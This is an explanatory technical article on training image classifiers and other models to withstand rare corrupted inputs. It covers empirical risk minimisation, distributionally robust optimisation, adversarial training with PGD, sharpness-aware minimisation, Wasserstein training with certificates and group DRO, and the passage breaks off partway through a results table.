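# Training models to withstand rare corrupted inputs: distributionally robust optimisation and sharpness-aware methods

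## Why average-case training neglects rare corrupted inputs

Ordinary training aims for good average performance on the training examples. Photographs taken through fog or with a noisy sensor may make up so small a share of those examples that a model can fail on most of them and still score very well overall. Robust training methods aim for good performance in some kind of worst case instead. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against the worst data distribution in a chosen set. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains it against small changes to its own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Both are closely related to adversarial training (AT), which alters the training inputs to make the model fail.

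Driving software shows why rare cases matter. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of Tesla's partial driving automation system, FSD, after four reported crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis by 2 July 2026, the date of its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency was still collecting information, and the letter does not link the crashes to how Tesla trained the system. But poor visibility that no attacker caused is the kind of hazard that robust training targets.

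### What ordinary training minimises

A loss function scores each of a model's outputs against the correct answer, with a higher number for a worse output. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and it fixes how often each kind of input turns up among them. Ideally an engineer would choose the weights with the lowest expected loss on the inputs the model will meet in use. Nobody knows that distribution, so the engineer minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples in hand:

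$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\ell$ for the loss. Minimising the average loss over the training sample is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) gives three reasons why ERM can fall short. The sample may be too small to cover the input space, it may contain errors, and the model may face a different distribution after deployment.

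Every example carries the same weight, $1/n$, in the formula. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 990 are clear and 10 are corrupted. Model A is right on 99% of the clear ones and 20% of the corrupted ones, for an average of 982.1 correct answers, or 98.2%. Model B is right on 98% of the clear ones and 80% of the corrupted ones, for an average of 978.2, or 97.8%. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ERM selects A. B's 60-point lead on corrupted photographs adds only six correct answers, while its one-point deficit on clear photographs loses 9.9.

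Which model is more accurate overall depends on the share of corrupted photographs. B overtakes A once that share exceeds about 1.6%. If a foggy month raises it to 10%, A's accuracy drops to 91.1% and B's only to 96.2%. ERM therefore selected the better model for 1% corruption, but that model was no longer the better one when the share rose. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the same pattern outside photography, for instance in speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents.

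This arithmetic can change when a model is overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example. Such a model can classify all the clear and corrupted training photographs correctly, so A and B may tie on the training data. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) start from the problem that many settings of the weights give similar training loss but perform quite differently on new data. ERM gives no reason to choose the setting that works well on foggy photographs.

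### Distribution shift, corruption and severity

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use. The foggy month is one example. Similarly, a model trained on one hospital's scans may lose accuracy on scans from another hospital's equipment. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes shifts in the inputs, in how often each label occurs, and in the relation between inputs and labels. Fog is a shift in the inputs because it changes how a stop sign looks but not its correct label.

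Common corruptions are damage that no attacker designed, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The standard benchmarks have five grades of severity, or strength of damage, from 1 (the mildest) to 5, and clean images get a separate score. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out grade 5 because it often hides the object that the model has to recognise.

However, the severity of an image's corruption is a poor guide to how badly a model will do. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On a benchmark of visual questions, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the average accuracy of nine of these models by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Resampling and geometric distortion did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. Most mild corruptions had almost no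 effect. A good average over corruptions can therefore hide a few bad failures, just as a good average over photographs can.

### Three places to put the worst case

The ideas behind a remedy existed in optimisation theory long before deep learning. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) recount in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under one known distribution, and robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst single outcome in a set. Stochastic programming relies too heavily on that distribution being right, while robust optimisation ignores probabilities and can be too cautious to use. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set, which machine-learning papers call the uncertainty set and Kuhn and colleagues call the ambiguity set.

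Adversarial training (AT) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) have the same two-level structure. An inner maximisation finds the worst case for the current weights, and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss in that case.

| Method | Objective | Where the worst case lies |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | $\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$ | In the distribution of the data: $Q$ ranges over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ |
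| AT | $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)]$ | In each input: $\delta$ is a change to that input within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ |
| SAM | $\min_\theta \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta+v; x_i, y_i)$ | In the weights: $v$ is a displacement no longer than $\rho$ |

$P$ is the training distribution, and the perturbation radius limits how far an input (in AT) or the weights (in SAM) may move. Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights, which the table omits.

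In the example of the 1,000 photographs, DRO could use an uncertainty set containing every mix with between 0 and 10% corrupted images. The inner maximisation then picks the 10% mix for both models, because both do worse on corrupted images. At that mix A is wrong 8.9% of the time and B 3.8%, so the outer minimisation selects B. If the set contained only the original 1% mix, DRO would reduce to ERM and select A, so the result depends on the choice of set. Duchi and Namkoong observed in several experiments that lower losses on hard inputs came with moderately worse average performance.

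AT takes the maximum inside the average, so each photograph gets its own worst alteration, but the ten corrupted photographs still count for 1% of the total. SAM doesn't change that share either. It looks for the one displacement of the model's weights that raises the average loss the most. The size of that rise is the sharpness, and SAM aims to settle in a region where the loss stays low all around. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that AT perturbs the samples, while SAM perturbs the weights and keeps the original samples. Of the three objectives, only DRO can directly make rare inputs count for more. If AT or SAM helps with fog, it has to do so indirectly, by changing what the model learns from the ordinary mix of photographs.

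### Finding the worst input

The inner maximisation in AT is a search for an adversarial input, a slightly altered example that raises the loss as much as possible. With thousands of pixels to alter, nobody can try every combination. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which has become the usual method. The search holds the weights fixed and starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. Then it moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If a pixel has strayed past the limit, the search puts it back on the boundary (this is the "projection"), and the cycle repeats:

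$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The word "descent" is a little confusing for a procedure that climbs. It is descent on the negative of the loss.

The network then trains on the altered image with its original label. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues altered each image in seven steps of size 2, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. These steps add seven gradient computations before each update of the weights, so training takes much more computation. The trained network was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

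PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, and the evidence in its favour is experimental. In tests that restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A one-step attack needs less computation but was a poor substitute at large radii, where networks trained against it withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

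AT with a limit of 8 searches only for changes of up to 8 per pixel. Thick fog changes many pixels by much more than that, so a foggy photograph generally lies outside the search region. Only tests can show whether resistance to tiny, malicious changes carries over to large, accidental ones.

### How the corrupted-image benchmarks work

The standard tests come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Each type has five severities, giving 75 versions of every image. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from one photograph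 to the next.

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so applying 15 corruption types yields 750,000 test images at each severity level. CIFAR-10-C corrupts the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in the same way. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C because it includes four that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning, but many experiments use only the common 15. Experiments also differ in which severity levels they report. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in reporting results only at level 5, and these are not comparable with averages over all five levels.

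For each type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network used as the baseline. They average the results over 15 corruptions to get the mean corruption error. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it measures only the increase in error caused by the corruption.

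The two scores showed quite different amounts of progress. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the mean corruption error fell to 76.7% of AlexNet's. On the version that subtracts clean error, ResNet-50 scored 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it had reduced AlexNet's. Years of improvement in average performance had added almost no robustness to corruption. Some larger designs did improve on both scores, so average-case training does not rule out robustness, but it does not require it either.

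Both benchmarks were built to test networks trained on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, and other distortions during training, but they discourage training on the test corruptions because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is. In earlier experiments, training on one kind of blur did not help networks handle other kinds.

If the training set contains no corrupted images, a DRO method that only reweights existing examples has no corrupted images to give more weight to. DRO then needs either a few corrupted examples or an uncertainty set that includes inputs nobody has collected. Studies that mix corrupted images into the training data test resistance to a known but rare corruption, which is easier to achieve than resistance to an unknown one.

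Results on small images also call for some caution. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the precursor of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images, the size used in CIFAR-10-C, did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Natural hazards and deliberate attacks

Safety researchers usually treat rare natural hazards separately from attacks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives each its own research agenda, one for "unpredictable accidents" and the other for "carefully crafted and deceptive threats". Its examples of accidents include stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions. Its examples of threats include malware altered to evade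 a detector.

Natural corruption and adversarial attacks are treated separately mainly because attackers target a model's weaknesses and weather does not. In the photograph example, model A's weakness matters about 1% of the time when images occur naturally, but an attacker who can choose the image will send a corrupted one every time. The natural frequency of corruption is therefore central to the first problem but nearly irrelevant to the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich accordingly define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change tailored to the classifier. Attackers, unlike weather, also adapt to defences, so a defence that works now may fail against later attacks.

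The inner maximisation in DRO looks for the worst plausible mix of conditions, as if an opponent had chosen it, even though no opponent chooses natural corruptions. It does this because nobody knows how common fog will be where the model is deployed, and the worst plausible mix is a safer guess than the mix in the training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the two problems might eventually merge, since a system built to withstand a malicious environment might also withstand an unlucky one. The ImageNet-C paper already contained a hint of this. Adversarial logit pairing had failed as a defence against small malicious changes after attackers found a way round it. Yet a network fine-tuned with it changed its answer between frames 41% less often on sequences of images with slight natural changes, such as noise, blur or snow.

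## Wasserstein training, where DRO and adversarial training meet

A DRO method that only reweights its training data cannot prepare a model for fog if no training photograph is foggy. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided this problem by including altered versions of the training examples in the uncertainty set. Their method is a form of adversarial training (AT) that replaces the fixed limit on each alteration with a penalty on its size. It also yields a certificate, a provable upper bound on the average loss under any shift up to a given size.

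### Reweighting examples or moving them

An uncertainty set is often a "ball", meaning every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Its contents depend on how one measures the distance. Divergences compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to each possible input. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z Q(z) \ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}$$

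Take the 1,000 photographs again, of which 10 are corrupted. Raising the corrupted share from 1% to 10% gives a divergence of $0.1\ln 10 + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.99)$, or about 0.14, so a KL ball of radius 0.15 contains the 10% mix. But if the training set has no corrupted photographs, $P(z)$ is zero for all of them and the divergence is infinite. No KL ball of finite radius then contains a distribution with any fog in it, however thin. The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences in probability, has the same limitation. (Chi-squared balls are still useful when the rare examples are in the data but have no labels, as a later section explains.)

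The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Formally,

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\left[c(z,z')\right]$$

where $M$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability in $P$ to where $Q$ needs it, and $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving one unit from $z$ to $z'$. If it costs 50 to turn a clear photograph into its foggy version, then fogging 1% of the photographs costs 0.5 and fogging all of them costs 50. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain images that nobody has collected, as long as they are close enough to images that somebody has. Sinha and colleagues make it infinitely expensive to change a label, so only the images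 can move.

Someone still has to choose the radius, and *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes the risks of a poor choice. If the ball is too small, it may leave out the true distribution, and then the worst loss inside it is no longer an upper bound on the true loss. If the ball is too large, the bound may be far above the true loss and the method too cautious.

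### Replacing the limit with a price

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is intractable for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed radius $\rho$ and charged a price $\gamma$ for movement. They replaced the loss on each training example $z_0$ with

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \left\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \right\}$$

and minimised the average of $\phi_\gamma$. An imaginary adversary may move the example anywhere, but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of cost. At a high price it hardly moves anything. A lower price allows larger moves, so the model trains against larger shifts.

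A duality theorem connects the price to the original radius:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\right\}$$

Here $\hat P_n$ is the distribution of the $n$ training examples. The left side can't exceed the right because, by the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, the loss at any destination is at most $\phi_\gamma$ at the starting point plus $\gamma$ times the transport cost of the move. The average transport cost is at most $\rho$, so every $\gamma \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the left side. It is harder to prove that the best of these bounds equals the left side.

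A fixed penalty per unit of movement makes the computation much easier than a limit on total movement, because the adversary can treat each photograph separately. Under a limit, any movement used on one photograph is unavailable for the others, so the adversary has to choose the changes to all of them together.

A one-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let the loss be $a x$ and the cost of a move be the squared distance. The adversary maximises $ax - \gamma(x-x_0)^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

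$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{a}{2\gamma}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(x_0) = a x_0 + \frac{a^2}{4\gamma}$$

With $a=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the point moves by 1. The loss rises by 2 and the penalty for moving is 1, so the adversary's net gain is 1. At $\gamma=4$ the point moves by only 0.25. The worst-case loss for a given radius is the minimum of $\gamma\rho + a\bar{x} + a^2/(4\gamma)$ over $\gamma$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the training points. The minimum is at $\gamma = |a|/(2\sqrt{\rho})$, which gives a worst-case loss of $a\bar{x} + |a|\sqrt{\rho}$.

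Every point moves equally far in this example because the loss has the same slope everywhere. If the loss is $x^2$, a penalty weight of 2 sends each point $x_0$ to $2x_0$, so a point at 1 moves by 1 and a point at 3 moves by 3. At a penalty weight of 1 or less, no worst point exists for any $x_0$ other than zero, because the adversary can always gain by moving the point further out.

To avoid that failure, the method's main condition is that the loss must be smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes at no more than some maximum rate, and the penalty for changing the input must be large enough to outweigh that rate. The penalised loss then has a single peak, which simple hill-climbing will find. Networks with ReLU activations, a very common design, do not meet this condition because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst input for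 such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

### The training loop

Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a training example and make a copy of it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and move the copy uphill on the penalised loss, $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$. The first step follows the gradient of the loss alone, because the cost is flat at the starting point. After that, the cost pulls the copy back towards the original. Sinha and colleagues took 15 such steps in their experiments.
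3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss at the copy's final position, this time with respect to the weights, and use it to update them.

The training loop is much like adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), but it needs no projection because a penalty on distance keeps the perturbed input near the original. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

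As in other forms of adversarial training, each copy keeps the weight of its original, so rare photographs get no more weight than they do in empirical risk minimisation.

### Adversarial training as a special case

The $p$-Wasserstein distance raises the length of each move to the power $p$, averages over the plan and takes the $p$-th root. For $p=1$ this is the average distance moved, and for $p=2$ it is the root mean square distance. Long moves count for more as $p$ grows, and at $p=\infty$ only the longest one matters.

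An infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ therefore allows every example to move by up to $\delta$ and none to move further. The examples no longer share a budget, so the adversary simply moves each one to its own worst point:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\le\delta} \ell(\theta;x',y_i)$$

The right side is the AT objective, so AT is DRO with a particular uncertainty set. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves this equivalence. It also proves that, for any finite $p$, an adversary that moves the distribution is at least as strong as a per-example adversary with the same budget.

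This is because the finite-$p$ adversary can make every change the other can, and can also move some images further than $\delta$ if it moves others less. With four images and $p=2$, it can move each by $\delta$, or move one by $2\delta$ and leave the other three alone. The root mean square distance is $\delta$ in both cases. Allowing uneven changes seems a better model of weather, which changes some photographs a great deal and leaves most of them alone.

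In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much it helps an attacker to be free to change some images more than others. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. With a limit of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) on the change to every image, average accuracy was 57.66%. When the limit of 8 applied to the root mean square of the changes over all the images, accuracy fell to 45.46%. The result depended heavily on the attack's loss function. A standard loss left accuracy at 79.00%, so Bai and colleagues switched to one with which the attack leaves images unchanged if the network already gets them wrong. A network that does well under a per-image limit can therefore be much weaker against an uneven attack.

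### Experiments on digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic points in a plane, labelled by their distance from the centre. The correct boundary was a circle, and about 70% of the points lay inside it. An adversary does the most damage by pushing these inner points outwards, so a robust boundary should lie further out than the ordinary one. Wasserstein training moved the boundary outwards. It was round with ELU activations but lopsided with ReLU activations, which the method's guarantee does not cover.

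They then trained small ELU networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For a fair comparison, they set the perturbation radius for three versions of AT to the root-mean-square distance that their own method had moved its examples. Every network, including the one trained with ERM, was at least 99% accurate on clean digits. Under PGD attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ERM network, and the Wasserstein-trained one made the fewest.

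The advantage did not extend to large attacks. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty on changing the inputs, in order to train against bigger changes, the methods became harder to tell apart. In another comparison, the rival networks were trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, as in Mądry and colleagues' version of AT. The Wasserstein-trained network did better against imperceptible changes but worse against large ones. These results are not encouraging for fog, which is a large change.

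The last experiment is the closest to a natural hazard. A simulated cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, for at most 400 steps. During robust training, an adversary shifted the state that followed each action towards a lower reward, subject to a penalty for the shift. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and making gravity five times stronger or weaker. Changes that made the task easier had no effect on either controller. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials for the original task and the harder versions.

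| Test condition | Ordinary training | Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Nobody had designed these changes to defeat the controller, and training had not included them. The gains are large and came without hurting performance on the original task. But the controller was a table of values for a few hundred combinations of angle and speed, and the only comparison was with ordinary training, so the result is weak evidence for how well a deep network would handle images of foggy roads.

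### What the certificate covers

The duality theorem gives an upper bound on the loss after a shift in the training data. A useful guarantee also has to cover the unknown distribution $P_0$ that produced those data. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

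for all weights, radii and prices at once. An engineer can compute the first two terms. The third, $\epsilon_n(t)$, allows for the limited size of the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, but increases with the complexity of the model and can be enormous for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues left it out of their plots and acknowledged that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical use. They also give a version for a fixed set of test examples, which needs no such term but covers only shifts of those examples.

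Both versions depend on finding the highest peak in $\phi_\gamma$. If the search stops at a lower peak, the computed bound is too low to guarantee anything. In the main MNIST experiment, the penalised loss met the single-peak condition for 98% of the training images. When $\gamma$ was halved, the condition failed for more than 10% of them, and Sinha and colleagues describe their method in that setting as a heuristic like the others.

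The certificate also bounds an average loss, so rare failures are still possible. An average loss of 0.05 can come from a loss of 5 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest.

### Tighter bounds and a cheaper adversary

Later work has loosened the smoothness condition. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that holds even for losses with kinks or jumps. For each distance, Chu takes the largest rise in loss within that distance of any training point, which gives a curve of rise against distance. For $p=1$, the lowest concave curve lying above it, read off at the chosen radius, bounds the increase in loss. The worst-case loss is usually estimated in one of two other ways. One multiplies the radius by the steepest slope the loss has anywhere, which is safe but often far too pessimistic. The other uses the slopes at the training points, which is accurate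 only for very small radii and is not a true upper bound. Chu's bound is hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so Chu uses a looser version built up layer by layer, which was still tighter than the steepest-slope bound in a regression experiment on real data.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, criticise fixing the penalty $\gamma$ because nobody knows in advance which radius a given value corresponds to. They set the radius directly and use a first-order approximation, in which for a small 2-Wasserstein radius $\delta$ the worst-case loss rises by about $\delta$ times the root-mean-square size of the input gradients. (In the example with loss $ax$, every gradient has size $|a|$ and the approximation is exact, with $\delta=\sqrt{\rho}$.) The adversary moves each image in proportion to its gradient, so the images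 where the loss is steepest move furthest. The theory requires a limit on the slope of the loss but not on how fast the slope changes.

Bai and colleagues used this adversary to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted ordinary attacks, for at most 20 passes through the original training images. Accuracy against the uneven attack rose for all five, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. Accuracy under a per-image limit rose by two to three points for the two networks trained only on the original images, but fell by one to three points for the three trained on extra data. All five lost clean accuracy, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. These are the best results from several training configurations, so they are probably slightly optimistic.

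### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of fog

None of these refinements changes what counts as a small move. The image experiments measure distance by comparing pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a thin haze that raises every value by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. Turning nine black pixels white moves it slightly less, 5.2, although nine pixels could cover a bird's head. Bai and colleagues used a Euclidean limit of 0.5 in their 2023 tests. The haze moves the image about eleven times that far, so AT with that limit cannot reach it.

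A 2-Wasserstein ball of the same radius does contain distributions in which up to 0.8% of the images are hazy, because it limits only the root-mean-square distance that images move. But the adversary maximises the loss, and a carefully aimed change raises the loss far more than haze does for the same distance. Training against this ball can therefore include no hazy images at all.

Blur, by contrast, can have a small pixel distance even when it destroys the edges a model relies on, because it barely changes smooth areas such as sky. In *VLM-RobustBench*, mild glass blur did more damage than strong darkening, even though darkening changes nearly every pixel.

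The theory allows other distances, since $c$ can be almost any cost. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives each type of shift its own distance function. It certifies accuracy by replacing each input image with a randomly shifted version, which avoids the search for a worst case. But somebody has to name the type of shift beforehand, and this is difficult for hazards that nobody has anticipated. (Wasserstein training on language-model preferences, which a later section covers, likewise needs a measure of distance between pieces of text.)

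A more general option is a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) develops a fast, approximate form of AT based on LPIPS and finds that it combines well with existing data augmentation. The paper also reports that plain AT with pixel distances improves accuracy on common corruptions if the perturbation radius is carefully tuned. Pixel distance can therefore help even though it measures corruptions such as fog poorly, although we cannot tell why from the certificate.

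## Group DRO for rare groups with known labels

Unlike Wasserstein training, which can alter photographs but gives rare ones no extra weight, group DRO leaves photographs unchanged and gives some groups of them more weight. It requires the groups to be defined in advance and every training example to be labelled with its group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the method to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They found that it helps reliably only when something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

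### The loss of the worst group

Suppose the training data fall into $m$ groups, and let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$. The uncertainty set of Group DRO contains every mixture of these groups, including a mixture that consists entirely of the rarest one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The group weights $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group. With losses of 0.2 and 1.2, an even mixture has a loss of 0.7, and no mixture has a loss above 1.2. Finding the highest loss over infinitely many mixtures therefore only requires comparing the $m$ group losses.

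The matching measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, that group is the corrupted photographs for both models. Model A is right on 20% of them and model B on 80%, so Group DRO selects B, regardless of the share of corrupted photographs in the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues preferred mixtures of named groups to a large divergence ball because such a ball can contain implausible distributions. But Group DRO can also be too cautious. A model C that classified 82% of both kinds of photograph correctly would have higher worst-group accuracy than B, so Group DRO would select C, even though this would lower overall accuracy at 1% corruption from 97.8% to 82%. B would still be selected if the uncertainty set capped the corrupted share at 10%.

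### Three datasets with one very small group

Each of the three datasets contains a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer on most training examples but has no real connection to that answer. A model that relies on the pattern fails on the groups where the pattern does not hold.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading pattern | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
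|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background of water or land | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | Negation words, which are common in contradictions | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the images. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and MultiNLI contains sentence pairs.

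None of these groups consists of corrupted inputs, but the statistical problem is much the same. The smallest group makes up about 1.2% of Waterbirds, 0.9% of CelebA and 0.7% of MultiNLI, close to the 1% of corrupted photographs in the running example. (A later section covers Group DRO on noisy images.)

### How the group weights change during training

An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at each step and update the network on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually:

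1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size $\eta$, then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network by ordinary gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by $q_g$.

If every group has its turn at once, the second step becomes

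$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 1 multiplies their weights by the exponentials of those losses, about 1.22 and 3.32. After normalisation, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would give 0.12 and 0.88. In practice the network is learning at the same time, and as its loss on the second group falls, the weights stop moving towards that group. A smaller step size slows the change. At 0.01, the first step would give weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025.

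Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, the expected error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the guarantee does not cover the paper's experiments. A pass through the data took less than 5% longer with group DRO than with ERM.

### Why large networks need strong regularisation

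The experiments used standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With the usual settings and long training, ERM and Group DRO both reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data. The loss was then close to zero on every group, so Group DRO had almost nothing to improve. Networks trained with either method still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. A network can memorise a small group, such as the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, without learning to recognise waterbirds in new images.

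Sagawa and colleagues then tried two kinds of regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data exactly. The first, weight decay, penalises large weights. They raised its strength from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second, early stopping, cuts training short. They made one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy on test examples, in per cent.

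| Dataset and regularisation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
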